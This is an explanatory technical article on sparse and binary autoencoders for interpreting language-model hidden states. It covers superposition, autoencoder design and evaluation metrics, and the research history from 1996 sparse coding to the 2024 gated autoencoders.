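# Binary and sparse autoencoders for interpreting the hidden states of language models

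## Hidden states, features and how a code is judged

Sparse and binary autoencoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a large language model to try to make that activity readable. The language model computes with long lists of numbers that are almost impossible for a person to interpret directly. An autoencoder converts each list into a code, usually a much longer list, in which almost every entry is zero (a sparse code) or every entry is either 0 or 1 (a binary code). Ideally, each entry stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a date. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside neural networks. Researchers still disagree about whether the entries correspond to anything the language model uses.

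### From tokens to hidden states

A language model takes in text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The models discussed here are transformers, which consist of many stacked layers (GPT-3 has 96). In the account given in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the token's first vector plus the outputs of all layers up to that point. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

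Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can hold information about a river mentioned ten words earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

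A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. This is usually the residual stream, though some autoencoders take the MLP's neurons or its output instead. To get training data, researchers run the language model over a large body of text and record the vectors. For the benchmark *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders on 500 million tokens each, using vectors from a single middle layer. They drew the vectors at random from a buffer of 250,000, so the autoencoder received each hidden state without the sentence around it and could use only the context already encoded in the vector.

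### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise. A neuron is monosemantic if it is active for exactly one feature and polysemantic if it is active for several unrelated ones. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so its activity alone doesn't show which of the four is present.

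For the residual stream the trouble starts earlier. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and have a model with exactly the same outputs. So there is no reason to expect the stream's 17th coordinate to mean anything. Neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, and this gives training some incentive to line features up with neurons. Sometimes it does. Gurnee and colleagues found apparently dedicated neurons for broad contexts such as Python code, mostly in middle layers, alongside many polysemantic neurons in early layers. (Some researchers have lately argued for reading neurons after all.)

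Why would a network mix its features in this way? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied one possible answer, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each one a direction and letting the directions overlap. In symbols, a hidden state is

$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

where $f_j$ is a fixed direction for feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. There are more features than dimensions, but for any one token only a few of the $a_j$ differ from zero. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for just 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. The number of *nearly* perpendicular directions, however, grows exponentially with the dimension, so the crowding can be mild.

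Superposition causes interference between features, but it works well as long as they rarely occur together. Suppose three features have directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, at strength 1, measuring the vector along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. If the first two are present together, each at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and setting the negative reading to zero leaves both features at half their true strength.

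Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks, at least very small ones, behave like this. They trained a network to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

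For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call it "one hypothesised cause" of polysemantic neurons. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because a network whose features lie on perpendicular directions will also have them if those directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The equation also assumes that every feature has a single straight direction, whereas the same survey cites work on models that represent days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional plane.

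Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third without committing to it. The choice of definition affects how autoencoders are judged, because under the third a model may have features that people have no words for, and a unit that nobody can describe might still match one of them.

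### Encoder, code and decoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input after passing it through some restricted intermediate form. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, lay out the standard arrangement. The encoder multiplies the hidden state $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector (a bias) and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The result is the code $z$, and each of its coordinates is a unit. The decoder multiplies the code by a second matrix and adds another bias, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

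$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The decoder's matrix holds one vector for each unit, and together these vectors form the dictionary. To reconstruct the hidden state, the decoder multiplies each active unit's vector by the unit's value and adds up the results. The code normally has many more units than the hidden state has dimensions; the SAEBench autoencoders have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000. The language model's weights stay frozen while the autoencoder trains.

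Suppose a hidden state is (1.2, 1.7), the dictionary has three vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and there are no biases. A sparse code can set the third unit to 2 and the others to zero, which gives a reconstruction of (1.2, 1.6) and a squared error of 0.01. A binary code cannot scale the vectors, so its best option is to switch on all three units, which gives (1.6, 1.8) and a squared error of 0.17. A dictionary trained for binary codes could contain a longer vector in the same direction as the third, but its length would be fixed, while the feature's strength may vary from token to token.

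The reason for the method is that the decoder's sum resembles the superposition equation. If hidden states are sums of a few feature directions, an autoencoder that has to rebuild them from a few dictionary vectors might learn the feature directions as its dictionary and the strengths $a_j$ as its code. Training rewards close reconstruction from a restricted code. The basic design restricts the code by penalizing the size of the units' values. Other dictionaries may meet this objective equally well, so training does not guarantee that the autoencoder finds the feature directions.

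### Sparsity and reconstruction

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare a dictionary with directly, so researchers rely on substitute measures, as Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Most papers report several of these measures.

L0 is the average number of nonzero units per input. If three tokens have codes with 2, 5 and 5 active units, L0 is 4. Because it is an average, L0 can be the same whether all units take turns being active or two units are active on every token and account for half the total. It also counts a unit with the value 7.31 the same as a unit with the value 1, although the exact value 7.31 can carry a good deal of extra information. A sparse code and a binary code with equal L0 are therefore not equally compact descriptions. A low L0 also does not guarantee insight. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an infinitely wide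 autoencoder that has one unit active at a time. It could have a separate unit for every possible hidden state and reconstruct each one perfectly without explaining any of them.

Explained variance measures how good the copy is. Add up the squared distances between the hidden states and their mean, then the squared distances between the hidden states and their reconstructions:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

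If the first sum is 200 and the second is 50, the explained variance is 0.75. Some papers give the remainder, 0.25, as the fraction of variance unexplained. Explained variance means little without L0. Karvonen and colleagues include as a baseline principal component analysis, a classical method that re-expresses the hidden state along new perpendicular axes. With all components kept, it reconstructs the hidden state perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions and the result is no easier to read than the original. Explained variance also weights each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it, which can differ greatly from how much that direction affects the model's output.

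Measuring the rise in next-token loss addresses this last problem by testing the reconstruction inside the model. Researchers run the model on some text, replace the hidden state at the chosen layer with its reconstruction, compute the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the predictions become. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. If that probability falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the loss rises by 0.22, from 1.39 to 1.61. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) uses the average rise as its main measure of performance.

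Other papers convert the rise in loss into a score called loss recovered, which compares the rise caused by the reconstruction with the rise caused by removing the hidden state. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2, and the loss with the hidden state set to zero is 10. The reconstruction has recovered 6.8 of a possible 7, or 97%. If the hidden state is instead set to its average value, and the loss is then 5.0, the same autoencoder recovers 1.8 of 2, or 90%. Shi and colleagues note that both conventions are in use, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable. The plain rise in loss avoids this ambiguity, but it is still an average over ordinary text, in which rare behaviour counts for little, and it measures all units together. It would also be zero for a code that copied the hidden state unchanged.

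### Sparse probing

Sparse probing, unlike the measures so far, depends on whether any unit means anything. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property of the text from numbers inside the model, and a sparse probe may use only a few of those numbers. Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probing to neurons, and others have since applied it to autoencoder units.

In the version Karvonen and colleagues use, the researcher collects texts that have a property (say, biographies of nurses) and texts that lack it, encodes all of them, and averages each unit's values over the tokens of each text. The *k* units whose averages differ most between the two groups go into a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes or no from a weighted sum. The score is the regression's accuracy on held-out texts. High accuracy at *k* = 1 means one unit is nearly enough to detect the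 property. Chanin tested an autoencoder with about 65,000 units for layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B model on 113 datasets and measured an average accuracy of 0.763 with one unit and 0.800 with five.

Probing works only for properties that somebody has labelled, and the result depends heavily on which examples the property is contrasted with. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of probing for politicians. If the dataset consists of the names of politicians and other people, the probe cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from a feature for political content in general. If it consists of politicians' names and random tokens, a feature for people of any kind would do nearly as well as one for politicians. A successful probe shows that a few units contain the information, but not whether the language model uses it.

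### Descriptions written and tested by language models

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of units by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and then scored the descriptions. The vast majority scored poorly, but the descriptions of somewhat over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. Researchers have since applied the same procedure to autoencoder units, and an interpretability score usually means a score of this kind.

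In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) record where each unit is active over 10 million tokens of text. They then show an explainer model 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and ask what the snippets have in common. A scorer model uses the resulting description to predict the unit's behaviour on new text.

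Descriptions based only on the snippets with the strongest activations tend to be specific but fail on weaker activations, and a test that uses only the strongest activations will not reveal this failure. Descriptions based on snippets from the full range of activations cover more but can be too vague.

The test has three common forms. In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts how active the unit is on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values. Strong activations dominate this score. For example, if the true values on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, the correlation is 0.97, although the prediction misses the weaker activation.

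Detection is a simpler test, in which the scorer uses the description to judge whether the unit is active anywhere in a snippet. In fuzzing, some of the snippet's tokens are highlighted, and the scorer judges whether the unit is active on those tokens. Suppose a unit is active on the word "return" in texts about tax, but the description mentions only the word. The scorer can do well at fuzzing, since it can tell a highlighted "return" from a highlighted "the", but at detection it will wrongly accept snippets about returning home. Detection, however, does not require the description to identify the right token. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test. People's ratings of descriptions of 81 units had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The group estimates that scoring 100,000 units with a 70-billion-parameter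 Llama model costs about 590 dollars by detection and 680 by fuzzing, but at least 3,600 by simulation.

Detection and fuzzing produce yes-or-no answers, which many papers summarise as an F1 score. Quirke and colleagues test each description on 50 snippets where the unit is active and 50 where it is not. Suppose the scorer correctly picks out 40 of the active snippets (true positives), misses the other 10 (false negatives) and wrongly accepts 10 inactive ones (false positives). Precision, the share of its positive answers that are right, is 40/50. Recall, the share of active snippets that it finds, is also 40/50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

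$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 40}{2 \times 40 + 10 + 10} = 0.8$$

F1 is preferable to plain accuracy because most units are inactive nearly all the time. For a unit that is active in 1% of snippets, a scorer that always answered "inactive" would be 99% accurate but have an F1 of zero.

The mix of active and inactive snippets in the test matters as much as the formula. The scorer from the example has 80% recall and raises false alarms on 20% of inactive snippets. In 10,000 snippets of ordinary text, with the unit active in one out of 100, it would find 80 of the 100 active snippets and raise 1,980 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.07, so a description can pass a balanced test and still be far too broad. SAEBench reports accuracy on sets of 14 snippets, 10 of them random, so a scorer that always answered "inactive" would get about 71% if none of the random snippets activated the unit. For the Gemma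 autoencoder mentioned above, Chanin measured an average score of 0.839. Rerunning the test with different random seeds showed that two such scores should differ by at least 0.016 before the difference is given much weight.

Detection, fuzzing and simulation test how a unit relates to the input text, not how it affects the model's output. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-2 work gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might prepare for a capital letter in the next word, or it might help count sentences, and the description "full stops" would score equally well either way. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated the GPT-4 descriptions as causal claims and intervened on the neurons. They found little causal effect even for the most confident descriptions, which also had high error rates as predictions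 of activity.

A low score can also be misleading. Paulo and colleagues found a unit in a Gemma model with a detection score of only 0.6 and no simple pattern in the text that activates it. Switching it on made the model write words related to reputation.

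## Sparse coding and the first autoencoders on language models, 1996 to 2023

Sparse autoencoders descend from a method for describing photographs. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to explain why many cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals each respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They conjectured that a few descriptors from a large set can describe any one natural image, and built an algorithm that learns such a set from examples. In 2022 and 2023, researchers began using a faster version of the same idea on language models.

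### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field treated a small patch of an image as a sum of dictionary vectors. Let $x$ be the list of pixel values in the patch, $d_i$ the $i$-th dictionary vector and $z_i$ its value in the code. The algorithm looks for a dictionary and codes that minimise the cost

$$E = \Big\lVert x - \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(z_i)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity in the code, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The pair tried $-e^{-z^2}$, $\log(1+z^2)$ and $|z|$ for $S$ and got similar results. All three give a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated in one unit than when it is spread out. With $|z|$, for example, the codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their absolute values add up to 1 and about 1.4.

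For each patch, the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and searches step by step for the code with the lowest loss. After every 100 patches, it changes the dictionary slightly to lower the average loss. About 4,000 updates produced a stable dictionary of 192 vectors for patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Most vectors looked like short stripes confined to one part of the patch, similar to the patterns that physiologists had measured in the cortex. Principal component analysis does not produce such localised patterns. When given artificial images composed from known components, the algorithm also recovered those components, even when they were not perpendicular. Nobody can run this test on a real language model, because its true components are not known in advance.

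The search is necessary because dictionary vectors overlap. If they were perpendicular and had length 1, the best value for each unit, leaving aside the charge for activity, would be the dot product of its vector with the input. With overlapping vectors, part of that dot product comes from the other active vectors, and the algorithm has to subtract it:

$$z_i = d_i \cdot x - \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j$$

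Each value therefore depends on the others. The discussion of superposition used three directions 120 degrees apart: $f_1 = (1, 0)$, $f_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $f_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Any two have a dot product of −0.5. Suppose the input is $f_1 + f_2$ and values may not be negative. The input's dot products with the three vectors are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the third unit stays at zero, and the other two have to satisfy $z_1 = 0.5 + 0.5z_2$ and $z_2 = 0.5 + 0.5z_1$. A solver that starts with both at 0.5 moves them to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on towards the solution, where both are 1. A different input may need different units, and therefore different equations, so the solver has to start again.

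The charge for activity is necessary too. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, call a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the input effectively has dimensions. An overcomplete dictionary can rebuild the same input in infinitely many ways. The three vectors above add up to zero, so raising all three values by the same amount changes nothing in the reconstruction, and (1, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 2) give the same vector. The charge makes the first of these the better code. (If negative values are allowed, as they were in 1996, (0, 0, −1) also gives the same vector and is cheaper still.)

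### Replacing the search with an encoder

A sparse autoencoder learns one function that computes the code for any input in a single pass. The first designs for language models used the encoder and linear decoder set out earlier, with ReLU as the nonlinear function:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases together to minimise

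$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

This is the sparse coding loss with a term that penalizes the absolute value of activity, usually called an L1 penalty. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the exchange as giving up precision for speed.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose an autoencoder for two reasons after trying several classic dictionary methods. First, they needed a method fast enough to train on billions of hidden states. Second, they worried that an iterative solver might be too strong and extract features from the hidden states that the language model itself cannot. An encoder with one matrix and a ReLU is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have similar abilities.

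Suppose the three rows of such an encoder are $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the decoder uses the same vectors, and there are no biases. The pre-activations are then the readings from the discussion of superposition, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The input $f_1$ gets the code (1, 0, 0), which the decoder turns back into exactly $f_1$. The input $f_1 + f_2$ gets (0.5, 0.5, 0), so its reconstruction is half as long as the input. The solver in the previous example started from these same values, but the encoder has no further steps to correct them. Doubling the values in the encoder's rows would fix this case, but the code for $f_1$ would then be (2, 0, 0), twice what it should be. O'Neill and colleagues later proved that an encoder of this kind cannot give the best code for every sparse input.

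The ReLU is indispensable, because without it the encoder and decoder collapse into a single linear map:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + b_{dec} = (W_{dec}W_{enc})\,x + (W_{dec}\,b_{enc} + b_{dec})$$

A linear autoencoder copies its input perfectly if the product $W_{dec}W_{enc}$ is the identity matrix, and when the code is at least as wide as the input, infinitely many pairs of matrices satisfy this. In the example, the decoder would turn the pre-activations for $f_1$, (1, −0.5, −0.5), into $1.5f_1$, and would scale every other input in the plane by 1.5 too. Dividing either matrix by 1.5 would then give a perfect autoencoder in which all three units are nonzero on almost every input. An L1 penalty could make the values smaller but would not switch units off, because a linear function is zero only along a line in the plane.

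A linear encoder also couldn't give each of the three features its own unit. Since $f_3 = -f_1 - f_2$, an encoder without biases that maps $f_1$ to (1, 0, 0) and $f_2$ to (0, 1, 0) must map $f_3$ to (−1, −1, 0).

### Why the parts look as they do

The code is wider than the hidden state because the superposition hypothesis implies more features than dimensions. How much wider it should be is a guess, and in 2023 researchers tried widths from half to 256 times that of the input. The decoder is linear because the hypothesis describes a hidden state as a plain sum. A linear decoder also ensures that each unit always contributes the same direction, whatever else is active, so a person can study one unit at a time.

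ReLU switches off units with negative pre-activations, but, as Shu and colleagues point out, it leaves small positive values that can add up to a dense code. The L1 penalty is meant to remove them. Penalizing the number of active units would be more direct, but that number does not change when a value falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow. The L1 penalty pushes every active value down at the same rate until it reaches zero. It also lowers the values of units that should be active, a fault that designers addressed in 2024. Its weight $\lambda$ has to be chosen by trial, because too high a weight harms the reconstruction and too low a weight leaves the code hard to read.

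The penalty works only if the dictionary vectors have a fixed length, normally 1. Suppose a unit has the value 2 and its vector has length 1. If the vector grows to length 10 and the value falls to 0.2, the reconstruction stays the same while the penalty drops by 90%. Training could continue this until the penalty was close to zero, without switching off any units. Olshausen and Field had also controlled their vectors' lengths, adjusting them so that every coefficient varied equally. Bricken and colleagues at first reset each vector to length 1 after every training step. They got a slightly lower loss by removing the part of each update that would have changed the length.

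Researchers agreed less on whether the encoder and decoder should share their weights. Huben and colleagues tied them, so that the encoder row that detects a feature is also the decoder vector that represents it. They expected the two to point in the same or nearly the same direction, and tying them halves the memory and leaves only one direction to interpret. Tying did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but they saw some loss of performance on MLP activations.

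Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder weights separate, which can prevent one feature from activating the unit for a similar one. For example, two features might have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. With tied weights, an input containing only the first feature gives activations of $(1, 0.8)$, so the second unit is strongly active even though its feature is absent. With encoder rows $(1, -1.33)$ and $(0, 1.67)$, the same input gives $(1, 0)$, and an input containing only the second feature gives $(0, 1)$. Each encoder row has tilted away from the other feature, and its cosine similarity with its own dictionary vector is 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

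Bricken and colleagues saw the same tilt in trained encoders, among units with closely related meanings. In a replication published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a unit's encoder and decoder vectors. However, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports high alignment in autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, though it still treats each unit as a pair of vectors, one that reads from the residual stream and one that writes to it.

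Huben and colleagues found that the encoder bias was always negative, so a unit becomes active only when the input extends far enough in its direction. Slight overlap with other features does not activate it. They used no decoder bias. Bricken and colleagues used a decoder bias to represent a typical hidden state. They subtracted it from the input before encoding and added it back at the end, so the dictionary only had to describe departures from it. Their tests on toy data had shown that the bias terms mattered a good deal.

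### From toy data to Pythia

Before settling on autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid superposition by training language models with very sparse neurons. The neurons remained polysemantic even when only one was active at a time, because training for next-token prediction favours polysemantic neurons. In a simple example, four equally common features are each followed by a different token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects only the first feature, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for two of the features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An autoencoder avoids this particular pressure because it is trained on squared error, after the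 language model is finished.

The first evidence that a simple autoencoder might be enough to identify features came from artificial data. In 2022, the London AI safety company Conjecture posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which describes a toy dataset of activations built from known features. A one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty could identify those features.

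Huben and colleagues built on this work in 2023. They mainly studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million hidden states, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. For the main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many units as the residual stream has dimensions.

They scored units by simulation. GPT-4 wrote a description of each unit from five fragments that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the unit's activity on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The first five units in one dictionary, not selected for quality, had widely varying scores. A unit for the number 5 (and, more weakly, for personal names) scored 0.57 and one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, but a unit described as "actions performed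 by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

On average, the units scored far higher than the stream's own coordinates, random directions and principal components. The best alternative was independent component analysis, an older method that looks for directions along which the data are as far from a bell curve as possible. The units' advantage shrank with depth, and by layer 4 of the smaller model they scored about the same as independent components. In the last layer they scored barely higher than the alternatives. The group suggested that features in later layers may be more complex, or may be better described by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

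A unit with a negative bias might be easier to describe simply because it is active on few inputs, whereas a principal component is active on half of them. Huben and colleagues therefore limited the other methods to the same number of active directions per input, but this explained only a small part of the difference in scores. Scoring on random fragments alone lowered all the scores, but the units still scored higher than the other methods, especially in early layers.

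An experiment gave some evidence that the units matter to the model's computation. The model had to name the recipient in sentences where Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives something to someone. The researchers also ran the model with Vanessa in place of Bob, copied unit values from that run into the original one, and measured how close the output came to the Vanessa output. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, copying a few units brought it closer than copying the same number of principal components. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage.

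However, these dictionaries lost a lot of information. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47, a lot for a change to one layer. Dictionaries trained on MLP activations also had many units that were never active. In some dictionaries with twice as many units as the layer had neurons, fewer than half of the units were active often enough to score.

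### *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic chose about the simplest language model that has an MLP. It has one layer, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. One of its neurons is the earlier example that is active on both HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on 8 billion vectors of neuron activity, and examined one with 4,096 units most closely. Because the model has only one layer, each unit affects the output almost linearly, so they could calculate which next tokens it makes more or less likely.

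To reduce the number of dead units, they also reset units at four points in training. Each unit that had been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps got a new dictionary vector, copied from an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly, and a weak encoder row in the same direction. This left 168 dead units out of 4,096, plus 292 that were active on less than one token in a million, and the group excluded both kinds from its scores. Nanda's replication, on another one-layer model, had no dead units, but more than half of its units were very rarely active and had almost the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of these rare units were active. Nanda could not find out what the shared direction meant.

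In the main comparison with neurons, one author rated examples without knowing whether they came from a unit or a neuron. The score, out of 14, covered the rater's confidence in an explanation, how well it fit the activating text and the effect on the output, and how specific it was. The median was 12 for units and 0 for neurons, for which the rater typically could not form a hypothesis. The test was small, with 162 units and neurons in total and a single rater. Anthropic's model Claude also wrote descriptions and predicted activity from them, and its predictions were significantly better for units than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge which tokens a unit or neuron makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for units and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

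Replacing the neurons' activity with the reconstruction preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides, compared with setting the whole MLP to zero. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. The group regards such percentages as overestimates, because a model with its only MLP removed is an especially poor baseline.

Larger dictionaries added new topics and also split existing units into more specific ones. With 512 units, the autoencoder had one unit for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third, which the researchers could not explain at first, to strings that decode to readable text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suspect that dictionaries of different sizes show the same features at coarser or finer resolution, in which case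 there may be no correct number of units. Similarly, in the Pythia experiments, accuracy changed smoothly with sparsity and no setting stood out as the right one.

### Weak activations and a model with shuffled weights

The clearest units were less specific when weakly active. Bricken and colleagues studied a unit for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active. That share rises to 98% for activations above 5 and falls to 25% when the unit is barely active, which is still almost 200 times the base rate. The blind ratings showed the same pattern across units, with strong activations fitting the explanation better than weak ones.

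Bricken and colleagues suggest that a dictionary vector may sit at a slight angle to the feature it approximates, so that other features activate it weakly. Weak activations have less effect on the output, and most of this unit's total activity came from Arabic text. They are a more serious problem for a binary code, because a barely active unit and a strongly active one both become 1 unless the threshold excludes the weak cases. In the Pythia work, a unit for apostrophes was also active, though less strongly, on other punctuation.

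Removing the Arabic unit's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing the unit at its highest value made the model produce Arabic text after a list of numbers. No single neuron had the same function; the one most closely correlated with the unit responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An autoencoder for a second language model, trained from a different random starting point, had a unit whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the Arabic one. Across all units, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

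The group also ran a control that should have produced low scores. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the language model, destroying what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. When Claude predicted activity from descriptions, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. Many of the shuffled model's units were active on one particular token regardless of context, which made them trivial to describe. Among the remaining units, those of the real model scored higher. For the shuffled model, Claude's judgements of which tokens a unit makes more likely were no better than chance. A score based only on where units are active therefore could not distinguish the trained model from the shuffled one. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported similar scores for trained and random models.

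## New activation functions and larger dictionaries, 2024

The L1 penalty makes a code sparse, but it also makes every active unit too weak. Take an autoencoder with one unit, whose dictionary vector has length 1, and an input that lies along this vector with strength $a$. If the unit takes the value $c$, the loss is

$$(a-c)^2 + \lambda c$$

The slope of this loss, $-2(a-c)+\lambda$, is zero at $c = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 gets the value 0.8. The correct value, 1, would give a loss of 0.4, all from the penalty, while 0.8 gives a loss of 0.36, with 0.32 from the penalty and 0.04 from the error. Every strength above 0.2 is reduced by the same amount, so 5 becomes 4.8 and 0.3 becomes 0.1, and anything weaker than 0.2 becomes 0. Researchers call this shrinkage, and statisticians already knew it from the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty.

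Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \hat{x}\cdot x}$$

If every reconstruction were 0.8 times its input, $\gamma$ would be 0.8. A value of 1 means no shrinkage. ReLU autoencoders had values below 1, which fell further as the penalty rose.

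ReLU has a related fault. The encoder bias controls both whether a unit is on and how strong its activation is, and no single value works well for both. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a toy model in *Jumping Ahead*. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is about 2 when its feature is present, and overlap with other features pushes it as high as 0.4 when the feature is absent. ReLU lets those weak false activations through. Lowering the bias by 0.4 removes them, but also reduces the 2 to 1.6.

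### Gated autoencoders

The Gated autoencoder of April 2024 computes the two things separately:

$$z = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{gate}(x-b_{dec})+b_{gate} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{mag}(x-b_{dec})+b_{mag}\big)$$

The first factor is the gate, which is 1 for each unit that passes the test and 0 for the rest. The second factor gives the strengths, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists unit by unit. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it does not push the strengths down.

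Using two full encoder matrices would increase the number of parameters by 50%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoided this by making each row of $W_{mag}$ a rescaled copy of the same row of $W_{gate}$, which worked slightly better than two independent matrices. Because the rows are proportional, a unit's gate opens exactly when its strength exceeds a fixed threshold. For example, if the gate opens when $w \cdot x - 1$ is positive and the strength is $2\,w \cdot x - 0.5$, then the gate opens when $w \cdot x$ exceeds 1, or equivalently when the strength exceeds 1.5.

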